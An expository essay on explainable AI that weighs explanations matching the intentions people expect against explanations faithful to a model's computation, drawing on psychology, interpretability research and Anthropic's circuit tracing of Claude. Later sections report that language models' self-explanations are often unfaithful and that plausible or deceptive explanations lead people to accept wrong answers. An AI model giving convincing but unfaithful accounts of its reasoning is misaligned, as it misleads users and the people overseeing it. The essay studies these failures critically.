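# Should explanations of AI models match the intentions people expect or the computation that took place?

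## What can "why did the model do that?" mean?

Explainable AI is the study of why AI systems produce the outputs they do and how to explain this to people. Someone may want to know why a translation program made a doctor male, or why a spam filter discarded an email. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that learn from data, and the engineers who build one can inspect every number inside it and still have no answer in ordinary language. One kind of explanation cites beliefs, goals and reasons, as people do when they explain each other's behavior. A competing kind describes the computation that produced the output.

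### One crash, several causes

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, imagine a self-driving car that has crashed into a wall. The speed limit was 20 km/h, but debris covered the car's camera and the software misread the 20 sign as a 50 sign, so the car drove at 50. It then hit a bump it could not observe and veered off the road into the wall.

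The debris, the misreading and the bump all belong in an answer to "why did it crash?", but they play different causal roles. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish them by asking what would have changed without each one. With a clean camera, the software would have registered a limit of 20, so the debris is a cause of the car's internal representation, meaning the software's picture of the world, which may be inaccurate. The camera and the sign are also causes of that representation. The representation itself, a limit of 50, comes next in the causal chain. The bump is an external cause. On a flat road, the software would still have registered the wrong limit and the car would still have been doing 50, but it would not have crashed.

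The scheme comes from psychologists' work on how people explain each other's behavior, so it also applies to people. A man robs a bank because he needs money, which is how he represents his situation. An illness that he has to pay to treat caused that representation. The faulty alarm that let him succeed is external because it had no bearing on his wish to rob the bank.

Each of these tests relies on a counterfactual, a changed version of the case used to ask what would have happened instead. The original question usually implies one too. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) concludes from a survey of the social sciences that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not just why P happened. Asking why the car was doing 50 instead of 20 leads to the debris, while asking why it ended up in the wall instead of just speeding down the road leads to the bump.

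The question's meaning also depends on whether "that" refers to the model's output or to the action that follows. Often the model outputs only a number, and the system around it turns the number into an action. Suppose a spam model gives an email a score of 0.9, and the mail program sends anything above 0.5 to the junk folder. The word "prize" adds 0.3 to the score and the unknown sender adds 0.25. Without "prize" the score would be 0.6, and with a known sender it would be 0.65, so neither change alone would keep the email out of the junk folder. Both changes together would, because they lower the score to 0.35. So "prize" has the largest effect on the score but, by itself, no effect on where the email goes. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) defines the explanation of a decision as a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are changed, but not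 when only some of them are. Here that set is the word and the sender together.

### Explaining and justifying

Even when it is clear which event needs explaining, someone who asks "why" may want a cause, an aim or a justification. The car went at 50 because of debris on a lens and whatever the software then computed. Its aim was presumably to keep to the speed limit. The speed was not justified, because the limit was 20, though a human driver who had honestly misread the sign might get some sympathy.

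Philosophers separate much the same questions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses Othello as an example. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello to kill her. But she was faithful, so his belief in the infidelity explains the killing, rather than the infidelity itself. Nothing justifies the act. The answers can also differ when the act is a good one. In the same entry, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she does it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If her press office published accurate obesity figures, the public would still not know why she introduced the tax.

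The same thing can happen with a model. Suppose an app labels a mushroom in a photograph as poisonous and adds that death caps contain toxins that destroy the liver. That is true, and a good reason not to eat the mushroom, but the app may have based its label on the colour of the moss in the background. As Jacovi and colleagues use the terms, an explanation answers "why did this behavior manifest?" and a justification answers "why is this behavior correct?", so a wrong output can be fully explained without being justified.

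### Beliefs and goals that people supply

The question about what the car was "trying" to do is the awkward one. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "intent" to mean a system of beliefs and goals behind a process, which we cite when we say that a woman drank water because she was thirsty. People also attribute intent to models. If a translation model keeps giving "doctor" male grammatical forms, a user may conclude that the model believes all doctors are male, even though it has no explicit system of beliefs. The intent that the user attributes to the model is called the expected intent. It is mainly a fact about the user, and may or may not correspond to anything in the model.

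Readers easily add an intention to an explanation that doesn't mention one. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a car crash, and their account of it mentions a misread sign and a speed, but no aim. A reader who assumes the car was obeying the limit it had registered is guessing from what they know about drivers. The guess is probably a good one, but the reader will also use it to predict what the car does at the next sign. Jacovi and colleagues leave open the philosophical debate over whether anyone can be right in attributing mental states to an AI, but people attribute them either way.

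### Between the input and the output

Whether or not a model has beliefs, a computation produced its output. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words. The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every position in the text by multiplying and adding numbers, including numbers from other positions. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a score for every token that could come next.

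During training, an algorithm sets the multipliers by adjusting them over an enormous amount of text to improve the model's predictions. Nobody writes down the strategies that result. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's account of research on its model Claude, describes them as contained in the billions of computations the model performs for every word.

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's computation with an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activity inside the model that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity that represents California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Before the swap, "it went from Dallas to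 Texas to Austin" was only a plausible explanation, because the model might have memorised the whole answer. The swap showed that this sentence describes part of the internal causal process, meaning the computation that actually produced the output, described accurately enough to predict how changing a part of it would change the output. Anthropic estimates that the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

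### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a model labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It labels the review "The soup was cold but the staff were lovely" as positive.

A highlight marks part of the text as important to the output, here perhaps the word "lovely". It is a mask that assigns each token a 1 or a 0. A feature attribution gives each token a score instead, so "lovely" might get +0.6, "cold" −0.3 and "soup" something close to zero. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to compute such scores. The simplest is to delete or mask a token and measure how much the output changes. Another uses gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if the numbers for that token changed very slightly. The paper puts masks and scores under the same heading, and both show which word mattered but not how the model interpreted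 it. Similarly, knowing that a road sign played a part in the crash doesn't tell the reader that the software mistook it for a 50 sign.

A self-explanation is the model's own account in words, such as "the reviewer liked the staff more than they minded the soup". If the model writes this account after its answer, the answer cannot have depended on it. In a chain of thought, the model writes out some reasoning first and then generates the answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the reasoning could have influenced the answer. But Sun warns that a coherent chain may still rationalise an answer that other factors produced.

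The newest kind puts an activation into words. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. According to the description produced for an activation partway through a rhyming couplet, Claude was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". As Anthropic acknowledges, these descriptions can be wrong, and they sometimes include details that were never in the input.

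### Faithful, plausible, both or neither

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to stop conflating an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Sun and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still use nearly the same definitions.

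Faithfulness and plausibility are independent, as an invented example shows. A housing office uses a model to mark tenants' emails as urgent, and an engineer tests it by intervention, editing an email and checking whether the mark changes. One tenant writes, "I can smell gas in the hall," and the model marks the email urgent. The word "gas" is a plausible explanation, and it is also faithful, because the mark disappears when the engineer replaces "gas" with "paint". Another tenant writes that the boiler has stopped and there is a baby in the flat, but omits the final full stop. The model marks this email urgent only because of the missing full stop. The mark disappears if the engineer adds one, but stays if the engineer instead replaces the boiler and the baby with a dripping tap. "The full stop is missing" is therefore a faithful explanation that hardly anybody would believe, while "A family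 with a baby has no heating" is plausible but unfaithful. "It arrived on a Tuesday" is neither, because the model never receives the date and nobody thinks of Tuesdays as urgent.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case.

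Better decisions by people who see an explanation don't show that the explanation is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that, as its explanation, marks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking marks, distrust the rest, and make better decisions, although the marks have nothing to do with how the model decided. Such a system seems too neat to meet in practice, but any link between sensible-looking explanations and correct answers would have some of the same effect. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation people can read is an approximation that loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful one. They would rather know when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

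Plausibility is similar to matching the intent people expect, but they are not the same. A housing officer who learns about the missing full stop may decide that the model treats careless punctuation as a sign of panic, and start expecting it to respond to spelling mistakes too. The explanation sounds absurd and is entirely faithful, yet it leads the officer to read an intention into the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard for such cases, aligned faithfulness, requires the explanation to be causally accurate and the model to behave as readers of the explanation assume it does.

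When someone asks why a model gave an output, should the explanation match the beliefs, goals and reasons they expect the model to have, or the internal causal process that produced the output? When one explanation can't match both, what should decide which one they get?

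## Why might an explanation be made to fit the intentions people expect?

An explanation might be made to fit the intentions people expect partly because readers will look for intentions anyway. People see beliefs and goals in almost anything that moves or makes decisions, including things that plainly have none.

### Angry triangles

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 undergraduate women a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others all saw living things, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman.

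Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people, then asked about their characters and motives. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted protection. Some of the questions were leading (one asked why the two triangles fought), but that hardly explains so much agreement about the disc's fear. When they ran the film backwards for 44 more women, all but two still saw human actions, though the stories varied far more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him.

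Heider and Simmel weren't testing whether these stories were correct, and it is hard to see what a correct one would be, since the large triangle was a piece of cardboard that somebody pushed a short distance before each exposure. Later researchers got the effect with even less. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of the work that followed, describes animations of 13 to 23 seconds in which various simple shapes act out stories, not only fights.

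### Choosing a reason

In *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes a framework of concepts that shapes how people interpret behavior before they consciously think about it. Its central distinction is between what someone does on purpose and what happens to them. People look for a cause when a man trips, such as a loose paving stone, but if he robs a bank, they look for the beliefs and desires that led him to do it, which Malle calls reasons. They may also mention what led to those beliefs and desires, such as the robber's illness, or what allowed the robbery to succeed, such as a faulty alarm.

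An observer who has decided that an act was intentional can still explain it by many different beliefs. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) studied how people choose among them, using a simple computer game in which a player searches boxes for the keys to the doors between it and a treasure chest. 41 participants watched animations of the game and, after each one, ranked three plausible statements about the player's beliefs. If the player walks towards box 1, most people would find it more natural to say that it thinks there is a key in box 1 than that it thinks box 2 is empty, even though it may well believe that too.

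Ying and colleagues scored each statement by how likely it was to be true, how informative it would be to a listener, and its causal relevance, which is roughly how much the player's moves depend on holding the belief the statement describes. Causal relevance alone correlated with the participants' average rankings at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for likelihood and 0.43 for informativeness. Likelihood and informativeness together reached 0.68, and in many scenarios they favoured the same statement as causal relevance did, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate these accounts of the rankings.

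Still, people who name a belief seem to be naming a cause. Readers will therefore treat an explanation that uses the language of belief as a causal claim, even if it sounds like a loose way of speaking. Someone who reads that a model "thought the email was urgent" will probably assume that the model would have done something else without that thought.

### Purposes in traffic

A triangle in a film has no decisions to explain, and the player in a computer game stands in for a person. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead examines how people explain what self-driving cars do. The researchers made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows down for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

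Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to describe what the blue car did, explain why it chose these actions over others to reach its goal, explain how the scene influenced it, and describe changes that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated all the responses except the plain descriptions of what the car did. Their ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation seemed were so similar that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality.

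People mentioned purposes even when nobody had asked for them. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let", although a few phrases on the researchers' list, such as "have to", are weak evidence of a purpose. Raters also thought an explanation was better the more it seemed to them to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted their ratings of quality better than mentions of other road users, or of the road layout and traffic laws, and was also the best predictor of whether they felt that the explanation let them judge when to trust the car.

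The preference for purposes is less one-sided than this suggests. Explanations written in response to the question about influences did as well as those written about goals, and both did slightly better, by similar margins, than explanations of what would have changed the car's behavior. Most explanations mixed several kinds. The influences in this study were things like pedestrians or road markings, and no one rated an account of the driving software, so the results can't show that people would prefer a purpose to a clear description of the computation.

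Gyevnar and colleagues also report that calling the car autonomous made no difference to the explanations people wrote. They told half the writers that the blue vehicle was a self-driving car and the other half just that it was a car. The two groups' explanations seemed equally good and equally concerned with goals. But the questions given to raters always called the car self-driving. The finding therefore shows that people write about the two in much the same way, and leaves open whether they would accept the same explanation of a human driver and of a machine.

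People don't seem to want every machine's decisions explained in terms of purposes. In an earlier experiment that Gyevnar and colleagues describe, an algorithm decided whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Participants were more satisfied with the explanation that 3 units would have kept the person within the limit than with the explanation that 5 units had put the person over it. A rule that counts drinks is perhaps too simple for people to think it has intentions.

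### A robot that gives reasons

None of these studies compared an account of goals with the computation that produced the behavior. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) came closer in *The Who in XAI* (explainable AI). They showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Each robot had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three took identical actions because the same algorithm controlled them. It had learned a score for how good each action was in each situation, and it picked the action with the highest score.

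The robots differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary language, another announced its moves ("I will move right"), and a third displayed the algorithm's numbers without labels. Participants ranked them on confidence, friendliness, intelligence, understandability and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Across all participants and questions, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as high for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves. The odds for the robot that announced its moves were 2.66 times those for the one that displayed numbers.

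Much of the enthusiasm for reasons came from the students, who preferred the reason-giving robot on all five questions. The lay people clearly preferred it to the announcing robot only on friendliness. On the other questions, the difference between the two robots was small enough that it could have been chance.

Ehsan and colleagues generated the popular reasons with a language system, separate from the algorithm that moved the robot, that was designed to produce what a person might have been thinking while doing the same thing. The numbers did determine the moves, so the robot that displayed them came closest to showing the internal causal process. Yet it came last overall, behind the robot with an invented human monologue, which came first. The comparison was rather unfair, since hardly anyone could have worked out what the numbers meant without labels. But it shows that people can like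 an account of a robot's reasons that has no connection with how the robot chose.

Participants read more than intent into the displays. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet judged the robot that displayed the numbers more intelligent. Some thought they could use the numbers to repair the robot, although they couldn't have learned from them why it rated one action above another. One lay participant called the same robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

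### Why talk of goals might be the right kind of answer

Describing a thing in terms of goals helps people predict what it will do, which is a better reason to explain it that way than that people like such explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this case in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he distinguishes several methods of prediction. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves from the physics of the chip, or by going through the program line by line. It is far quicker to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then to look for its best move. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance.

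Using this stance doesn't require a view about whether the program has a mind. Someone who thinks its beliefs are real will expect the same move as someone who thinks they are a convenient fiction. Heider and Simmel took the stance themselves when they listed the scenes of their film. They wrote that the triangles fought and chased, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

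Explanations that name a goal can also be useful because they remain true when circumstances change. In an example from Gyevnar and colleagues, a driver who intends to go home will take another road if the usual one is closed. A list of turns would have predicted only the usual route. For a navigation system, or a robot sent to fetch food, the goal may well be the most useful thing to know.

Researchers have documented people's habit of taking the intentional stance much more thoroughly than they have tested how well it predicts what a particular machine will do. The stance works for the chess program because programmers built the program to win and it is good at winning. It fails for the model that marked a tenant's email as urgent because of a missing full stop, since a sensible housing officer would not care about the full stop. The stance tends to fail where a system has learned an odd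 shortcut, which is also where someone is most likely to need an explanation.

According to Miller's survey, the researchers Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle argue that people will expect explanations of artificial agents in the terms they use for human behavior, because they assign human-like traits to these agents. De Graaf and Malle conclude that autonomous systems should explain themselves as people do. Miller agrees that these expectations, and the biases that come with them, can improve how people interact with a system that explains itself.

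Jacovi and colleagues partly reach the same position by changing what counts as a successful explanation. By their definition, an explanation succeeds if it leaves the reader with a mental model (a picture of the system that the reader uses to predict it) that further observations don't contradict. Faithfulness can help with this, but they don't treat it as strictly necessary. People often accept explanations from each other without any guarantee that they are correct.

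This definition is attractive because a reader can apply it without seeing inside the model. Its drawback is that the quality of the reader's mental model depends on which cases the reader happens to try. Jacovi and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the search for contradictions is limited. For example, a tenant who believes that the email model worries about babies and heating could send ten more emails, all with missing full stops, and find nothing that contradicts the belief.

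### The double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, and others decide whether those reasons are good enough. Nobody asks for a description of the judge's neurons. Since people justify their actions by citing beliefs and goals, the paper draws on Dennett to propose that algorithmic decisions be explained in similar terms, in preference to describing the system's inner workings.

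The philosopher John Zerilli, who led that work, has since argued that an explanation should have the structure of an explanation by intent, or something close to it, and should also let people keep track of how the system behaves, so not every convincing story qualifies. He thinks these two features are, in many cases, enough for someone to assess whether an automated decision is justified.

This argument is about justification, and a good justification can leave the cause of a decision unknown, as it did with the Chancellor's sugar tax. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the tax is a good idea, but it would matter to anyone trying to predict her next decision. Zerilli's requirement about tracking behavior deals with part of this problem, but it brings back some of the causal accuracy that the comparison with judges seemed to make unnecessary.

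### Do people know their own reasons?

The comparison also relies on the claim that people's explanations of their own behavior are no more faithful than a plausible story about a machine would be. The best-known evidence for this is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best. The pairs were identical. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

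Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain those judgements using shared ideas about what usually makes people like or do things. As evidence, the researchers note that outsiders who only hear about an experiment tend to give the same explanations as its participants. If participants had direct access to the processes behind their judgements, their explanations should be more accurate than the outsiders'.

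In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 percent of these trials. In most of the others, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. These explanations are confabulations, which are fluent but false accounts that give no sign of being false.

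Psychologists soon disputed what the stocking study and others like it showed. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that experimenters often find an effect by comparing many people, while each participant sees only their own case. A shopper who looks at one row of stockings once cannot see a pattern that appears only across dozens of shoppers. Smith and Miller thought the useful question was when people have access to their mental processes, since they evidently sometimes do.

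Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately on information they are attending to at the time. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud can report the intermediate results because they are holding them in mind. When people are asked later about general causes, they are more likely to answer with an inference. "Why did you choose these stockings?" asks for such a cause, and the shoppers may never have attended to the stockings' position.

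A newer study of choice blindness, *People Confabulate With High Confidence When Their Decisions Are Supported by Weak Internal Variables* (Benjamin Rebouillat, Jean Maurice Leonetti and Sid Kouider, 2021), used a brain–computer interface to follow people's decisions while deceptive cues gave them false information about what they had chosen. The participants still had some internal evidence of their real decision, but the false cue outweighed it. They confabulated most when that evidence was weak and variable. They were also more confident in the false reports than in the genuine ones, so a listener who relied on confidence would have been misled.

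### Should machines get the same allowance?

Some human explanations report what the speaker was attending to, while others are guesses that anybody could have made, and neither the speaker nor the listener can always tell which is which. Zerilli and colleagues are right that demanding perfect transparency would hold a machine to a higher standard than a judge, but that doesn't mean a machine's explanation may be unfaithful whenever a person's might be.

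People check human explanations when much depends on them. If an employer accused of discrimination gives a reason for rejecting a candidate, a court can look at how the employer treated other candidates before believing it. We are relaxed about the stockings example because nobody was harmed. The standard for human explanations varies with the stakes, and people who compare them with machine explanations usually choose a lenient one.

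Explanations are also easier to check for a machine than for a person. An engineer with access to a model can give it the same email a thousand times with one word changed, but nobody can return a shopper to the moment before the choice and rearrange the stockings. We accept poor evidence about people partly because we can't get anything better, and that reason is much weaker for software.

The biggest difference between explaining people and explaining models is how far we can trust the shared ideas that people use to fill the gaps. People learned those ideas by living among other people, so their guesses about one another are often right even when nobody has examined the thought process. A shopper who says she chose a jumper because it was soft is probably correct, whether she introspected or guessed. We have no such reason to trust the same ideas about a model that learned from millions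 of emails and may rely on punctuation.

Copying human explanation could therefore copy its weakness and leave out what usually makes up for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly compare the gap that psychologists found in human introspection with the verbal accounts that researchers now train AI systems to produce. They argue that in both cases, words that accompany a process can be mistaken for a report on it. In tests, language models' explanations of their own answers are often unfaithful.

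### Who wants to be persuaded?

Jacovi and Goldberg raise an objection that would hold even if people were satisfied with explanations by intent. People explain things for purposes such as teaching, checking what someone else has understood, assigning blame and persuading. Persuasion is a purpose of the person giving the explanation. Someone who asks why a model gave an output usually wants to understand how the model reached it, not to be convinced that the output is right, even when it is.

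If developers train a system to give plausible explanations, its incentives differ from the reader's. This does the most harm when the model is wrong. The error is an innocent mistake if the explanation exposes it, but an explanation that makes the error convincing is closer to a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider pursuing plausibility an ethical problem. They want the system to show the steps it took and let readers decide whether those steps are plausible.

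Researchers often measure an explanation's plausibility by comparing the words a model highlights with the words human annotators marked, or by asking people what they think of the explanation. A model can score well on either measure by learning what people would have pointed to, even if it relied on something else to produce its output.

This objection is to persuasion, and an explanation can mention goals without trying to persuade anyone. "The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross" is a good answer if the car would have driven on if the pedestrians hadn't been there. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that readers will attribute intent anyway, and their standard of aligned faithfulness allows for it, but they reject choosing an explanation because it is convincing.

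Recent experiments suggest that convincing explanations lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Participants relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when the model included explanations, meaning supporting details.

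Length alone can have a similar effect on confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when shown its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They overestimated it less when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities.

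Valdemar Danry, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that were meant to deceive, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change Their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often Than Honest Explanations*. Participants judged whether news headlines were true. False verdicts strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more when they came with a deceptive explanation than when they came without one. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

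None of these three experiments compared explanations that cite a model's goals with explanations that don't, so they are evidence about convincing explanations in general. They are relevant to the intentions people expect to the extent that people find explanations that cite goals convincing, and the ratings that Gyevnar and colleagues collected suggest that they often do.

Kim and colleagues also found that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that came with a list of sources or an explanation that contradicted itself. The contradictions apparently led readers to doubt the answer. A developer who revises explanations until they read as people expect could easily remove such contradictions without correcting the wrong answer.

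## Why might an explanation be made to fit the internal causal process, and how is the fit tested?

People need to know what produced a model's outputs if they want to repair the model, check that it isn't relying on something forbidden, or predict what it will do in new conditions. An explanation that only matches their expectations can satisfy them but leave them unable to do any of this.

### What a wrong explanation costs

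In the housing office example, the model marks emails as urgent when the final full stop is missing. If it fails to flag an email about a flooded kitchen, staff who believe that it responds to mentions of babies and broken boilers will conclude that it was trained on too few emails about floods, and will add more. That might help by luck. An engineer who knows about the full stop would strip the punctuation from the training emails, so that the model had to learn something else.

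A false explanation can also fit every case so far and fail as soon as conditions change. Suppose the office introduces a web form that adds a full stop to every message. Staff who believe the explanation about babies and boilers will expect no difference, but the model will stop marking any messages as urgent.

Expectations are least helpful when a model relies on something it shouldn't. If a company tells its engineers to keep applicants' sex out of a hiring model, the model may still infer it from a netball club or a women's college on a CV. An explanation designed to sound reasonable will mention experience and qualifications, because people expect those to matter, but it need not mention netball. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons when they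 refuse credit, partly to prevent discrimination.

None of this strictly requires looking inside the model. The engineer can find the full stop by editing emails, but somebody has to think of trying it, and there are very many other things to try.

Even a perfect account of a model's computation describes only the model, not the thing it predicts. A model might predict lung disease from patients' postcodes, and a faithful explanation would report this, but it wouldn't show that postcodes damage lungs. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that better models and better explanations can't close this gap. Accurate predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model works in the same way as the thing it predicts.

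### Maps of a network that had learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations of image classifiers that look right usually are right. They might be, since a good model and a sensible person might well rely on the same things. A saliency map is a feature attribution for pictures that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the label. At the time, researchers often judged these maps by eye, so a map seemed to be working if it highlighted the bird in a picture the network had labelled as a bird.

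Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights (the multipliers set during training) with random numbers. They started at the output layer and worked back layer by layer, making a new map at each stage. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

The maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, while those from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change. Two more methods, including the widely used integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Their maps show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, and this pattern lost any relation to the original almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird after several stages of randomisation.

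The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. An outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation for the label "bird", regardless of how the network chose that label.

A second test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of those labels. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit.

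*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated the earlier verdict on particular methods by finding that the results of the weight test depend on the pictures used. Its experiments used images of multiple objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both highlighted the correct object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. These results give no reason to prefer one method to the other. In a picture of a single bird, almost any map will highlight the bird, which may be why some methods did so badly on the original test.

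The 2018 experiments showed that a map can look right while containing almost no information about the network. The test can detect a map that doesn't depend on the weights, but a map that passes may still be wrong about what the weights do.

### From Dallas to Austin

An intervention like Anthropic's swap of Texas for California is a stronger test because the explanation has to predict the result of a particular change. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

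Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Their analysis used features, which are components of the computation that become active in response to something specific, such as a word or a topic. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it, then drew a graph of which features strengthened which others. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both led to features that make "Austin" a more likely output.

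This graph was only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by suppressing features in the model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

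If the model had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing the Texas features should have made no difference. But the answer changed to "Sacramento", not "California", so the new features must have gone through whatever turns a state into its capital. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

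The two-step explanation is still incomplete, because the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

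### A stand-in for the model

The features in these graphs belong to a trained replacement for part of Claude, not to Claude itself. A single artificial neuron in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, so a graph of neurons would be very hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained the replacement to avoid this problem. It imitates the output of the neurons in each layer using features, only a few of which are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

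The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest replacement they had built for a smaller model, using prompts that the smaller model completed correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the smaller model's about half the time.

To study a single prompt, they therefore add a correction wherever the replacement's results differ from the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt only because they built it to, and it may compute that output differently. The corrections have no interpretation, and the graph can show that information moved from one word to another without showing why.

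Ameisen and colleagues compared the corrected replacement model with the original model by making the same change in both. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer, so a long chain of steps in a graph is less trustworthy than a short one.

Some design choices make the graph easier to read but less accurate. When the researchers used a separate replacement for each layer on a prompt about Copenhagen, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Their preferred replacement, whose features can act on many layers, collapsed this path into the first layer. If the original model passes the information along in stages, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

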